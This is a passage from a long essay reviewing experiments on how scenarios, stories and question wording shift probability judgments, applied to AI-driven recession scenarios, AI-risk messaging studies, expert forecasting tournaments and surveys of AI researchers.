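Unpacking a category can also lower its judged probability. Sloman and colleagues found this effect in *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment* (2004) when the listed cases were unusual. People rated death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" as less likely than death from disease, presumably because the examples drew their attention away from more common causes such as heart disease and cancer. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz found another exception in *A Note on Superadditive Probability Judgment* (1999). When people know almost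 nothing about a question, the probabilities they give to a claim and its opposite can add up to less than 100%.

An author who lists several believable ways for AI to cause a recession will therefore tend to make a recession seem more likely, while a list of far-fetched ways could make it seem less likely. The many reasons a predicted recession might not happen usually aren't listed separately. They include slow adoption of AI by companies, expensive computing power, and government intervention. Each may be unlikely by itself, even if together they are probable. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios make an outcome reached through a series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways.

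### Imagining and explaining an outcome

In the Polish experiment, people judged the probability of the whole detailed description. Readers of an AI scenario are more likely to wonder whether the crash at the end will happen, by any route. Experiments on imagination are closer to the readers' situation, because participants picture or explain an outcome and then judge how likely that outcome is.

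In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978), 97 undergraduates imagined the result of the coming American presidential election. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought he was more likely to win, and those who imagined Gerald Ford winning thought Ford was. The experimenter chose which winner each student imagined, so the difference can't be explained by one group knowing more about the election.

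Explaining an outcome has a similar effect. In a 1977 experiment by Ross and colleagues, participants read the case histories of psychiatric patients and explained why a patient might later do something specific, such as commit suicide. They knew the event was hypothetical but still came to think it more likely. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) cites similar results for elections, sports and people's expectations of their own success. In one study, people who had explained a theory about social behavior remained more confident in it a week later.

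Imagining an event can change what people do as well as what they expect. *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance* (Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter, 1982) reports that people who imagined being arrested or winning a contest thought that event more likely to happen to them. In another experiment in the paper, 47% of residents who had pictured themselves enjoying cable television later subscribed, compared with 20% of those who had only heard about its benefits. The subscriptions are weaker evidence about beliefs, since picturing cable television may simply have made people want it more.

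Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed such experiments and proposed a common cause. When people imagine or explain something, they temporarily assume it is true and look at how well it would account for the evidence. This changes which evidence they look for and how they interpret it, so they consider other possibilities less. Koehler argued that any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true will have this effect. Citrini's memo fits the description well, because its narrator treats the crash as having already happened.

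Imagining an outcome can make it seem more or less likely, depending on how easy it is to picture. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, Sherman and colleagues (1985) had people imagine catching an invented illness. People thought they were more likely to catch it when the symptoms were familiar and concrete, such as headaches and muscle aches, and less likely when the symptoms were vague and hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. This may help explain why writers who want readers to take an unfamiliar AI disaster seriously describe a product manager's salary instead of macroeconomic feedback.

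No one appears to have directly replicated Carroll's election experiment. The broader effect has better support. Researchers have found it with many kinds of events, and according to Tešić and Hahn, studies consistently find that explanations increase confidence. But most participants in these studies invented their own explanations. People who read someone else's scenario do less of the explaining themselves and may find the scenario easier to reject.

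### Explaining more than one outcome

If people overrate an outcome because they have stopped considering the alternatives, explaining an alternative should make them overrate it less. Hirt and Markman tested this with 548 students, who read detailed statistics about two fictional high school football teams, Norwood and Medway, that were about to play each other. Some students explained why one team might win, and others explained two different possible results. All of them then predicted the outcome.

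On a scale that combines the predicted winner and score, where positive numbers favor Medway, students who explained nothing averaged −0.17, those who explained a big Norwood win averaged −0.58, and those who explained a big Medway win averaged 0.40. The last two groups differed by almost one standard deviation. Students who explained two results averaged between −0.01 and 0.10, depending on the pair, which was not significantly different from those who explained nothing.

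The second result could even favor the same team. Students who explained both a narrow and a big Medway win still mostly remembered facts that favored Medway, but their predictions were no longer biased toward it. Hirt and Markman believe that explaining a second result reminds people that the outcome is uncertain, which prompts them to consider further possibilities. In a similar experiment about whether risk-takers make good firefighters, people who explained two possible answers also mentioned others they had not been asked to explain.

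The alternative does have to be believable. In a further experiment by Hirt and Markman with 115 baseball fans, a control group explained nothing. The others explained why the Montreal Expos might win their division, and some of them then explained a win by another team. For some, this was the Florida Marlins, a team in its first season with almost no chance of winning. The plausibility of the alternative affected how well the method worked.

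Someone who has just read about an AI-driven crash could do the equivalent by writing down how the same improvements in AI could lead to slow growth or an ordinary boom. A token paragraph about a utopia might do little. The method can also inflate probabilities for many outcomes at once, as Philip Tetlock's scenario exercises did with experts. This couldn't happen on the football scale, where a prediction could favor Medway only at Norwood's expense. People who consider several AI futures can catch this by checking that their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes add up to no more than 100%.

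### From one sentence to a long scenario

The Polish scenario added a single event, while an AI scenario may add hundreds of details. If they all fit the story, their combined effect might be much stronger, but these experiments didn't test that. A long text also gives readers more chances to find something they don't believe. Tversky and Kahneman found that people rated "Bill is bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby" as less probable than either statement alone, so clashing details can make a story less convincing.

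Long scenarios also contain arguments. The forecasters read that the Soviet Union might invade Poland, but nobody explained why it would or how Washington would respond. Citrini's readers learned how software companies charge for their products and who lends them money. This makes Tarleton's objection stronger for AI scenarios than for the original experiment, because readers have more chance of learning about a cause they had truly missed. Only a same-content control can separate that from the effect of the story.

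The forecasters in these experiments were also judging only the following year, and the football game was only a few weeks away. People who judge what AI will do over several years have fewer facts to check a story against, so a vivid one could influence them more. But they may be more willing to admit that they don't know, and give the same cautious answer whatever they read.

The size of the effect is just as hard to generalize. The two groups of forecasters differed by a little over threefold, which is similar to the change in a reader who goes from 10% to 25% after reading about a crash. But the lowest options on the forecasters' scale included 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%, so moving up one step could multiply an estimate by five, and the groups differed by less than one such step. The students' estimates for the flood differed by a factor of 1.4, which would move a reader from 10% to only about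 14%.

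## Experiments on stories, fiction and AI risk messages

In most of the experiments on detail and imagination, people read a single sentence or invented their own explanations. Other researchers have given people at least several paragraphs to read and measured their beliefs afterward. Only some of these trials can separate the effect of a story from the effect of the facts and arguments in it.

### Stories against statistics

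Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, asked 985 people to estimate the probability that a randomly chosen review of an invented product was positive. Participants knew that every possible number of positive reviews was equally likely, so the sensible starting estimate was 50%. Each person judged three products. For one, they received a statistic, for example that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another, they received a story, which said whether a single review was positive and described the reviewer's experience in six or seven sentences, such as an evening of stale sushi and rude service. For the third, they received no information. They gave estimates immediately and again a day later, and more accurate estimates gave them a better chance of winning $30.

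Thirteen reviews look like much stronger evidence than one diner's bad evening, but they don't always justify a larger change of mind. Given the starting assumption, the chance that a further review is positive is:

(positive reviews seen + 1) / (reviews seen + 2)

For 4 positives out of 13 this is 5/15, and for one negative review it is 1/3. Both should lower the guess from 50% to about 33%. (The exact answer is slightly lower, because the review to be guessed may be one the participant has already heard about.)

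On average, the statistics initially moved people's guesses by 20.6 percentage points and the stories by 18.3. A day later, the effect had shrunk to 5.6 points for the statistics and 12.3 for the stories. The published version of the paper, *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), reports that the effect shrank by 73% for statistics and 32% for stories.

People did not overreact to the stories when they first read them. They moved their estimates by an average of 18.3 points, while a single review justified a move of 18.7 even if the description deserved no weight. By the next day they were giving the stories too little weight and the statistics far too little. The stories gained influence relative to the statistics only because people forgot them more slowly.

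The next day, 61% of participants correctly remembered that they had read a story and whether it was good or bad, while only 27% remembered as much about a statistic. Among those who remembered, the two kinds of information kept about the same influence. Graeber and colleagues attribute the forgetting to interference between similar memories, since one set of review figures is much like another. The gap between stories and statistics grew as the number of products rose from one to three to six, and stories that resembled each other also faded faster. Asking people to picture a typical review when they read a statistic made the statistic's effect last longer but didn't change their first guess.

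A reader may therefore remember Citrini's product manager long after forgetting the job figures in Citadel Securities' rebuttal. Someone who reads a new AI disaster story every week would probably mix the stories up. In a column republished by RIETI, a Japanese research institute, the three economists conclude that statistics work best shortly before people act and stories work best when there is a delay. If so, memory can explain little of what traders did the morning after Citrini posted its memo. Memory could matter more for an opinion poll months later, but the experiment followed people for only one day.

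### When the evidence is worth nothing

In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) asked 1,500 people to estimate what share of analysts had rated an invented company positively, again from a starting point of 50%. Participants saw one analyst's recommendation. For some companies it came alone, and for others with a paragraph of reasons, such as praise for the executives' vision and discipline. The researchers then revealed whether the analyst had been talking about this company or a different one. If it was a different one, the text was not evidence about this company, so the estimate should clearly have returned to 50%.

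After an irrelevant recommendation without a story, estimates stayed 1.3 points away from 50% in the direction the analyst had recommended. With the story, they stayed 4.2 points away, so the story added 2.9 points. In a further experiment, participants knew before reading that the text was about another company, and the story still added 3.1 points. Delivering the story by video seemed to strengthen the effect slightly, but the difference from text could easily be chance.

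This is clear evidence that a story can move beliefs further than it should, though the excess is small. Moving from 50% to 54.2% means treating the text as if it had a likelihood ratio of about 1.18, when the correct ratio is 1. The same ratio would move a reader from 10% to 11.6%.

Detail alone may not produce the effect. When Musolff and colleagues replaced the glowing or damning paragraphs with neutral ones, the extra movement fell to 0.9 points, not statistically distinguishable from zero. About a third of the original effect came from people who said the story had not influenced them. People were also more confident after a false story than after a false recommendation, even though their estimates were further from the right answer.

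Participants knew nothing else about the invented companies, which probably made them easier to sway than an analyst who has followed American Express for years. But a paragraph about a company's management is a much weaker story than a long account of an economic collapse.

### Reviews of vividness and narrative

Psychologists long expected vivid messages to be more persuasive than dull ones. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments in *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* (1982) and found little support for this. They suggested that the effect was hard to detect in the laboratory because participants read whatever they are given, so a dull text gets as much attention as a vivid one. Outside the laboratory, the vivid text attracts more readers.

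Experiments have given that explanation mixed support. *Vividness Can Undermine the Persuasiveness of Messages* (1993), by Kurt Frey and Alice Eagly, found that vivid wording made a message less persuasive when people were free to let their attention wander, apparently because it distracted them from the argument. But *Revealing the Elusive Effects of Vividness* (2016), a meta-analysis by Jérôme Blondé and Fabien Girandola, combined the results of many studies and found that vivid messages were more persuasive on average.

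Taylor and Thompson's point about attention still applies to AI scenarios. Citrini's memo reached a far larger audience than a dry note on software companies' debts would have. A trial in which everyone reads the assigned text can't measure this advantage. The advantage isn't necessarily a bias either, since someone who reads sound facts only because a story made them interesting has still learned something.

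Stories have shifted beliefs more consistently than vivid wording has, but many of the experiments compare seeing a story with seeing none. Kurt Braddock and James Dillard combined studies of this kind in *Meta-analytic Evidence for the Persuasive Effect of Narratives* (2016). Seeing a narrative had a correlation of about 0.17 with beliefs that matched it, equivalent to a difference of roughly a third of a standard deviation between the two groups. Because the comparison groups hadn't seen the narrative, this figure includes the effect of any facts and arguments in the narrative.

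A 2015 meta-analysis of health messages by Simon Zebregs and colleagues found that statistical evidence had a stronger effect than narratives on beliefs and attitudes, while narratives had a stronger effect on people's intentions. The finding about beliefs matches the first-day results of Graeber and colleagues' experiment, in which statistics had a slightly larger effect.

### Picking up false facts from fiction

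A story can also mislead people about facts that have little to do with its plot. Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger tested this in *Learning Facts from Fiction* (2003). Participants read short stories that made claims about the real world in passing. Some of the claims were false. For example, a character might call St. Petersburg the capital of Russia. On a later general-knowledge test, people gave more correct answers when a story had included the right answer and more wrong answers when it had included a false one. They often thought they had known the false answers before the experiment.

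Readers can reasonably learn from fiction, because novelists usually invent the characters but keep the geography accurate. Readers go wrong when they trust every background detail equally and then forget where it came from. Knowing that a story is fictional offers limited protection. Musolff and colleagues cite earlier psychological research in which being absorbed in a story sustained readers' beliefs that matched it, even though they knew it was made up.

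Citrini's invented headlines are fairly unlikely to mislead anyone, since a reader in 2026 can see that a headline from 2027 isn't real. An error about the present would be more dangerous. If a scenario misstated how much investment funds had already lent to software companies, readers would have little reason to doubt the figure, and they wouldn't know from a fiction label which background facts to check.

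### The same facts in two styles

*(Un-)scientifically Spun* (Banerjee and Momsen, 2025) came closer to separating content from presentation. Each of the 2,346 US participants read one of six short texts about carbon dioxide. Two texts presented CO₂ as harmful, two presented it as beneficial, and two reached no conclusion, with one of each pair in a scientific style and the other in an unscientific style. ChatGPT wrote the texts, and the researchers checked that both styles had the same number of facts in the same order and were about the same length. Participants rated the harm done by current CO₂ levels from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

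The content of the texts affected ratings much more than their style did. Texts about harm raised the average rating by 5.9 points, and texts about benefits lowered it by 18.5. The unscientific text about harm raised ratings by 6.6 points and the scientific one by 5.3, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.27). The unscientific text about benefits lowered ratings by 20.5 points and the scientific one by 16.5 (p = 0.064).

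Banerjee and Momsen conclude that the unscientific style was more persuasive, mainly because it had a larger effect on people who already leaned toward the text's conclusion. Among participants who were initially less worried, the unscientific text about benefits lowered ratings by 15 points and the scientific one by 9.6. The evidence among worried participants who read about harm was weaker (p = 0.083). These subgroup results deserve more caution than the overall comparison. Both versions were narratives by the researchers' definition, so the trial compared two styles of narrative and did not test narrative against a plain list.

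The change in beliefs didn't lead to a change in behavior. Participants could earn donations for a carbon-offset charity by doing a tedious number-searching task, and neither the content nor the style of what they had read significantly affected how much of the task they did.

### Warnings about AI

Most experiments on AI messages compare people who received a warning with people who received none, so they measure the combined effect of the warning's facts, arguments and presentation.

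*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the three largest of these experiments, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. The researchers preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. One group read five headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines and text from real news items in the style of the *New York Times*. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw no headlines.

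The headlines about human survival raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, where the increase was 0.31 points and no longer significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses. The capability question asked how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" the harm, so some readers may have accepted that AI could cause a catastrophe without thinking that it probably would.

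Hoes and Gilardi mainly asked whether talk of extinction distracts the public from harms such as bias and misinformation, and found no consistent evidence that it does. Their "narratives" are news themes, such as existential risk, and the headlines do not tell a connected story.

In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang assigned 2,440 US adults to a control group or to one of three short texts. According to UC Merced's summary, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), each text described experts who expected AI to replace workers ranging from software engineers to nurses. The texts gave different dates for this forecast: 2026, 2030 or 2060. The earliest was about two years after the survey, which took place in March 2024.

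When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups, readers were modestly more concerned about unemployment caused by technology than the control group. But nearer dates generally did not increase concern, and only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about job loss. The researchers suggest people may have found it more credible than a forecast of imminent disruption. None of the texts changed support for job retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation.

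If that is right, readers were discounting a claim they found implausible, as they should with weak evidence. The result also casts doubt on the idea that setting a scenario only two years ahead necessarily makes it more alarming. However, readers can easily miss a date in a short text, while Citrini dated every stage of its imagined crisis.

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes a much rougher set of polls. The group asked about 570 Americans how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered. Each person then read one of eleven short arguments and answered again. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%.

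In an earlier version of the poll, which listed counterarguments below each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. This reversal resembles the results for football fans and students who explained more than one outcome, and it fits Schwartzstein and Sunderam's prediction that a rival interpretation weakens a persuasive one. But the two versions were separate polls, so this isn't a randomized comparison. People may also have learned from the counterarguments, in which case lowering their estimates was reasonable.

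The main poll's small increase is hard to interpret. One of the eleven arguments was a decoy, which claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, although it was among the least effective at raising their estimates. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for persuasiveness and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. Many of the changes were probably noise, such as people failing to hit the same point on a slider twice.

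### A talk at Harvard

Views shifted more in a live audience. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

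The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if its development continued largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 stayed in the same range. Estimates rose by an average of 12 points among people who had heard little about the subject and 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

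Learning would produce that pattern, since people who already knew the arguments would learn little from them. But newcomers would also be easier to persuade with a bad argument, because they have fewer counterarguments ready.

Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall shift. The ratio compares the hypothesis that people who changed their minds moved up at the observed rate with the hypothesis that they were equally likely to move up or down. It is strong evidence that the audience's answers rose, but it does not measure the evidential weight of the talk. A single person who moved as the audience did as a whole, from 50.5% to 56.9%, would have treated the entire event as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3.

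There was no control group, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the arguments. The audience had just spent an hour with a speaker whose position was plain, and some may have felt pressure to agree, although the survey was anonymous. They had also chosen to attend, and 93% had agreed beforehand that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About half of the roughly 180 attendees are missing from the matched results. Soares, who wanted to persuade the audience, is also one of the paper's two authors.

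People who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign of genuine updating. Musolff and colleagues' results make this less reassuring, since their participants were more confident after uninformative stories.

Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered a randomized trial in June that would show 1,500 people one of three educational videos. One explains how technology can replace workers, another explains how it can make them more productive, and the control video covers the Coase theorem, an unrelated idea in economics. The trial can show the effect of different economic arguments, but it doesn't compare a story with a plain version of the same material. The registry listed no results as of late October 2026.

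### Changing only how an AI text is written

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) edited seven to eight pages of published articles into two versions with the same content, one of which described AI in human terms. That version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The texts covered either language models or the systems that recommend products and videos. The study had 718 readers after excluding people who failed a reading test.

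The human-like wording had no substantial effect on people's views about losing control of AI, the replacement of workers, safety testing or AI's overall impact. Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses, favored a small effect or none. This is more informative than failing to find a significant difference.

Another 97 people read excerpts from articles that warned of catastrophe and compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Their views did shift substantially, so the survey could detect a change. But these articles differed from the others in facts and arguments as well as tone, so the comparison can't show which mattered.

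The table shows the changes measured in several trials on a common scale, where 100 is the distance between the lowest and highest possible answers. The questions differed between trials, so only large differences between rows mean much.

| Trial | What differed | Change, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and Momsen, content | Before and after reading about CO₂ | 5.9 up for harms, 18.5 down for benefits |
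| Hoes and Gilardi | Headlines about extinction or no headlines | 6 to 7 on the five-point scale, 3 on the ten-point scale |
| Kestin and Soares | Before and after a talk and discussion | 6.4 |
| Banerjee and Momsen, style | Unscientific or scientific wording of the same facts | 1.3 for harms, 4.0 for benefits |
| Musolff and colleagues | An irrelevant recommendation with or without a story | 2.9 |

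The differences are between 1 and 4 points in the last two rows, where the researchers held the evidence constant or made it worthless. Average differences this small could still matter in a market if a few investors reacted much more strongly than the rest and traded on their reactions.

None of these trials used anything as long or as dramatic as Citrini's memo. The closest is in Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, which surveyed 111 people with experience in AI research or engineering and randomly assigned each of them a short reading. One was an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay about the near future of AI, which Field chose as a vivid and emotional scenario. The others were a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one by the technologist Bill Joy, and a *WIRED* article about AI that didn't mention extinction.

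Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading. Concern rose slightly overall, but Field found no significant differences between the readings. One respondent dismissed the assigned text as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the trial could have missed any effect that wasn't large. The four texts also made different arguments, so there was no control text with the same content as Aschenbrenner's excerpt.

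## Studies of experts and professional forecasters

The added detail about Poland swayed professional analysts, even though experts ought to be harder to sway with a story than other people, because they know more facts that the story has to fit. Field's small trial on people with AI experience was inconclusive. Other researchers have asked experts to write their own scenarios, argue with each other for weeks, or answer similar questions in different wordings.

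### Imagining the breakup of Canada

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political experts' forecasts for about 20 years and checked them against events. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he contrasts hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big theory, with foxes, who combine many ideas and question their own. Foxes generally made better forecasts, but they did badly in one of his experiments.

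Consultants sell scenario exercises to companies as a cure for overconfidence. Managers imagine a wider range of futures than usual and write a full story for each, including the forces that would drive it. Tetlock had experts do this for the possible breakup of Canada and for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, according to Bryan Caplan's *Mind Wide Open*. Afterward, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%.

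Only one of the outcomes could happen, so those probabilities were too high overall, whatever Canada's real prospects were. If the exercise had inflated every probability by the same factor, an outcome that deserved 10% would have received 15.8%. That is like treating imagination as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.7, compared with 1.18 for the irrelevant stories in Musolff and colleagues' experiment.

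The inflation was greater for scenarios of change than for the status quo, and it grew with detail, according to Steve LeCompte's review *Expert Political Judgment*. It was also greater for experts than for educated outsiders, and greater for foxes than for hedgehogs. Caplan reports that foxes who specialized in the topic did worst. They presumably knew enough to think of a believable route to almost any outcome, while hedgehogs dismissed the odd ones.

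The same experts could give too much weight to scenarios they had only imagined, yet they reacted too little to real events. When a forecast turned out wrong, hedgehogs changed their views by only 19% of the amount that Bayes' theorem required, and foxes by 59%.

When Tetlock showed the experts that their probabilities added up to more than 100%, hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts. Foxes tended to scale down their new numbers in proportion. For example, a fox who had given an outcome 60% out of a total of 158% would end up at 38%, even if the original forecast had been 20%. Forecasts can therefore still reflect the story's influence after they have been corrected to add up to 100%.

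The effect on accuracy is less certain. Caplan reports that experts raised their probabilities for events that never happened, which made their forecasts worse, but LeCompte calls the evidence limited. The evidence depends on what happened in two countries. Canada stayed together, but in 1995 Quebec came within about one percentage point of voting for sovereignty, and a slightly different vote would have made the experts who raised their probabilities look more accurate. Exercises about the past also helped by bringing experts' memories of their old forecasts closer to what they had actually predicted.

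### Forty-five minutes of training

Tetlock and his colleagues later tested whether people could learn to use scenarios without making this mistake. They did so in a tournament that IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, sponsored from 2011 to 2013. In the first year, they randomly assigned about 1,600 forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). The forecasters worked alone, alone but able to see other people's forecasts, or in teams. They answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

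The scenario module took about 45 minutes and taught people to think of new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees. It also taught them not to overpredict change, and not to give mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Collins adds in *Better forecasting* that the training covered identifying the drivers of events and considering best and worst cases. The probability module taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

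The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a forecast and what happened. In their version, 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. A forecaster who gives an event 90% scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't:

(0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02

(0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62

Scenario training improved scores compared with no training (p < 0.001), but probability training improved them more (p = 0.026). The table shows when each kind of training helped on questions open for at least a month. Each figure is a simple average of the scores for the three ways of working.

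| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenario | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Across all three periods, scenario training lowered the average score by about 5% and probability training by about 13%. Most of the benefit of scenario training came in the first week, when forecasters had the least news and a list of possibilities was probably most useful. The researchers kept probability training but dropped scenario training in the second year, so they did not repeat this comparison.

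The result doesn't contradict the Canadian exercise. Tetlock's experts wrote elaborate stories about one country's future, while the trainees learned a general method that included a warning against the experts' mistake. The trainees then applied the method to questions that stayed open for an average of 102 days, and received regular scores. No group wrote scenarios without the warning, so the trial can't show whether imagining scenarios helped or only the arithmetic did. Tetlock still saw a use for scenarios, and *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2021) proposes combining them with probabilities.

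### Eight weeks of argument about AI

Experts who overestimate the likelihood of scenarios they write themselves may still resist other people's scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists debated threats to humanity with superforecasters, who had unusually accurate records in earlier tournaments. The two groups disagreed widely about AI. Few changed their minds, even though the organizers offered money for persuading others.

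In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with fewer people and more time, in a project later published in *Risk Analysis* (Tetlock et al., 2025). The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 people who were skeptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were concerned that it would. For eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated online and talked on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

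The skeptics' median probability of a catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 would produce the skeptics' shift, and a ratio of 0.75 would produce the concerned group's. These changes were small, and the debate didn't cause all of them. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

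Misunderstanding doesn't explain the stalemate, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well. The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their views closer together. They expected one of the best candidates, an evaluation of whether AI systems could operate autonomously, to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points. Long-term beliefs also made no clear difference to the accuracy of short-term forecasts. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

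The concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting. An AI scenario is largely an argument of this kind, so the skeptics would probably discount one however well written, and they might do so even if its reasoning were sound.

Most of the concerned participants had probably heard the main arguments before and had little reason to change their minds, so we can't conclude that both groups were too stubborn. But people can also resist a new account because they are attached to an old one. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock describes an experiment in which people watched a vague picture become clearer. Those who saw it from the start recognized it later than those who came in halfway, because their first guesses interfered. He also recalls a former CIA deputy director saying that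 analysts new to East Germany noticed its collapse before the veterans did.

### The wording of a question

AI researchers' forecasts can differ by decades depending on how the question is framed. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the fall of 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the answers should be similar. But the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of machines reaching this level for all tasks by 2047, and for all occupations only by 2116.

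Wording may not explain all of that 69-year gap. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering about all occupations, researchers considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they thought machines would take over last. Thinking about specific jobs may have reminded them of obstacles. If so, concrete detail made the outcome seem more distant, the opposite of its usual effect in the experiments on imagination. Some researchers may also have estimated when companies would actually replace workers, although they were instructed not to.

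Grace and colleagues also varied the format of their questions about timing. Half the researchers gave the probability that machines would do every task within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The even chance came after 34 years in the first format and 17 years in the second. Asked one way, researchers collectively thought the milestone more likely than not within 20 years, and asked the other way, they thought it less likely than not. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so the survey's headline dates combine the two with equal weight. Those dates also depend on how analysts turn each person's three answers into a curve and then combine the curves, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

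A smaller wording effect looks more like the conjunction fallacy. One group estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median was 5%. Another group estimated the probability that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI, which is only one way AI could cause it. Their median was 10%. The medians exaggerate the difference, because people favor round numbers and a small shift in answers can move the median from 5% to 10%. The averages were 16.2% and 19.4%, and with almost 2,000 respondents that gap is probably too large to be chance. A smaller survey in 2022 found the same pattern. Naming a cause seems to have made AI researchers judge the outcome more likely, much as it did for the forecasters in Istanbul.

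The time period in a question can also matter. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, give the rule for turning a constant yearly risk into a longer one, where f is the yearly probability and T the number of years:

probability over T years = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

A 1% risk each year becomes 63.4% over a century. People tend to underestimate how fast such risks accumulate, and some just repeat the yearly figure. Two people with the same belief could report very different risks if one was thinking about the next year and the other about the next century.

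The largest reported wording effect comes from a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute. The researchers gave college graduates examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to estimate the risk of extinction from AI in the form "1 in X". This lowered the graduates' estimates by a factor of about 750,000. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its researcher surveys, Katja Grace replies that only one study has found such an extreme effect, and that nobody knows whether the lower answers are more reliable. She adds that researchers who have thought a lot about advanced AI don't give lower estimates than other researchers, although they have had more time to compare the risk with rare events such as lightning strikes.

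These surveys describe opinion in 2023, and the dates they forecast are now outdated. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but had not released the results when Grace wrote her reply in October 2025. The comparison between wordings is less outdated, because the randomly chosen groups answered in the same season and knew the same facts about AI, so a new model can't explain the differences between them.

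### Experts who rate written scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys experts about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the project, whose panelists include computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and members of the public. In one question, panelists considered three short descriptions of AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society. In the rapid scenario, it writes prizewinning novels, outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops cancer cures.

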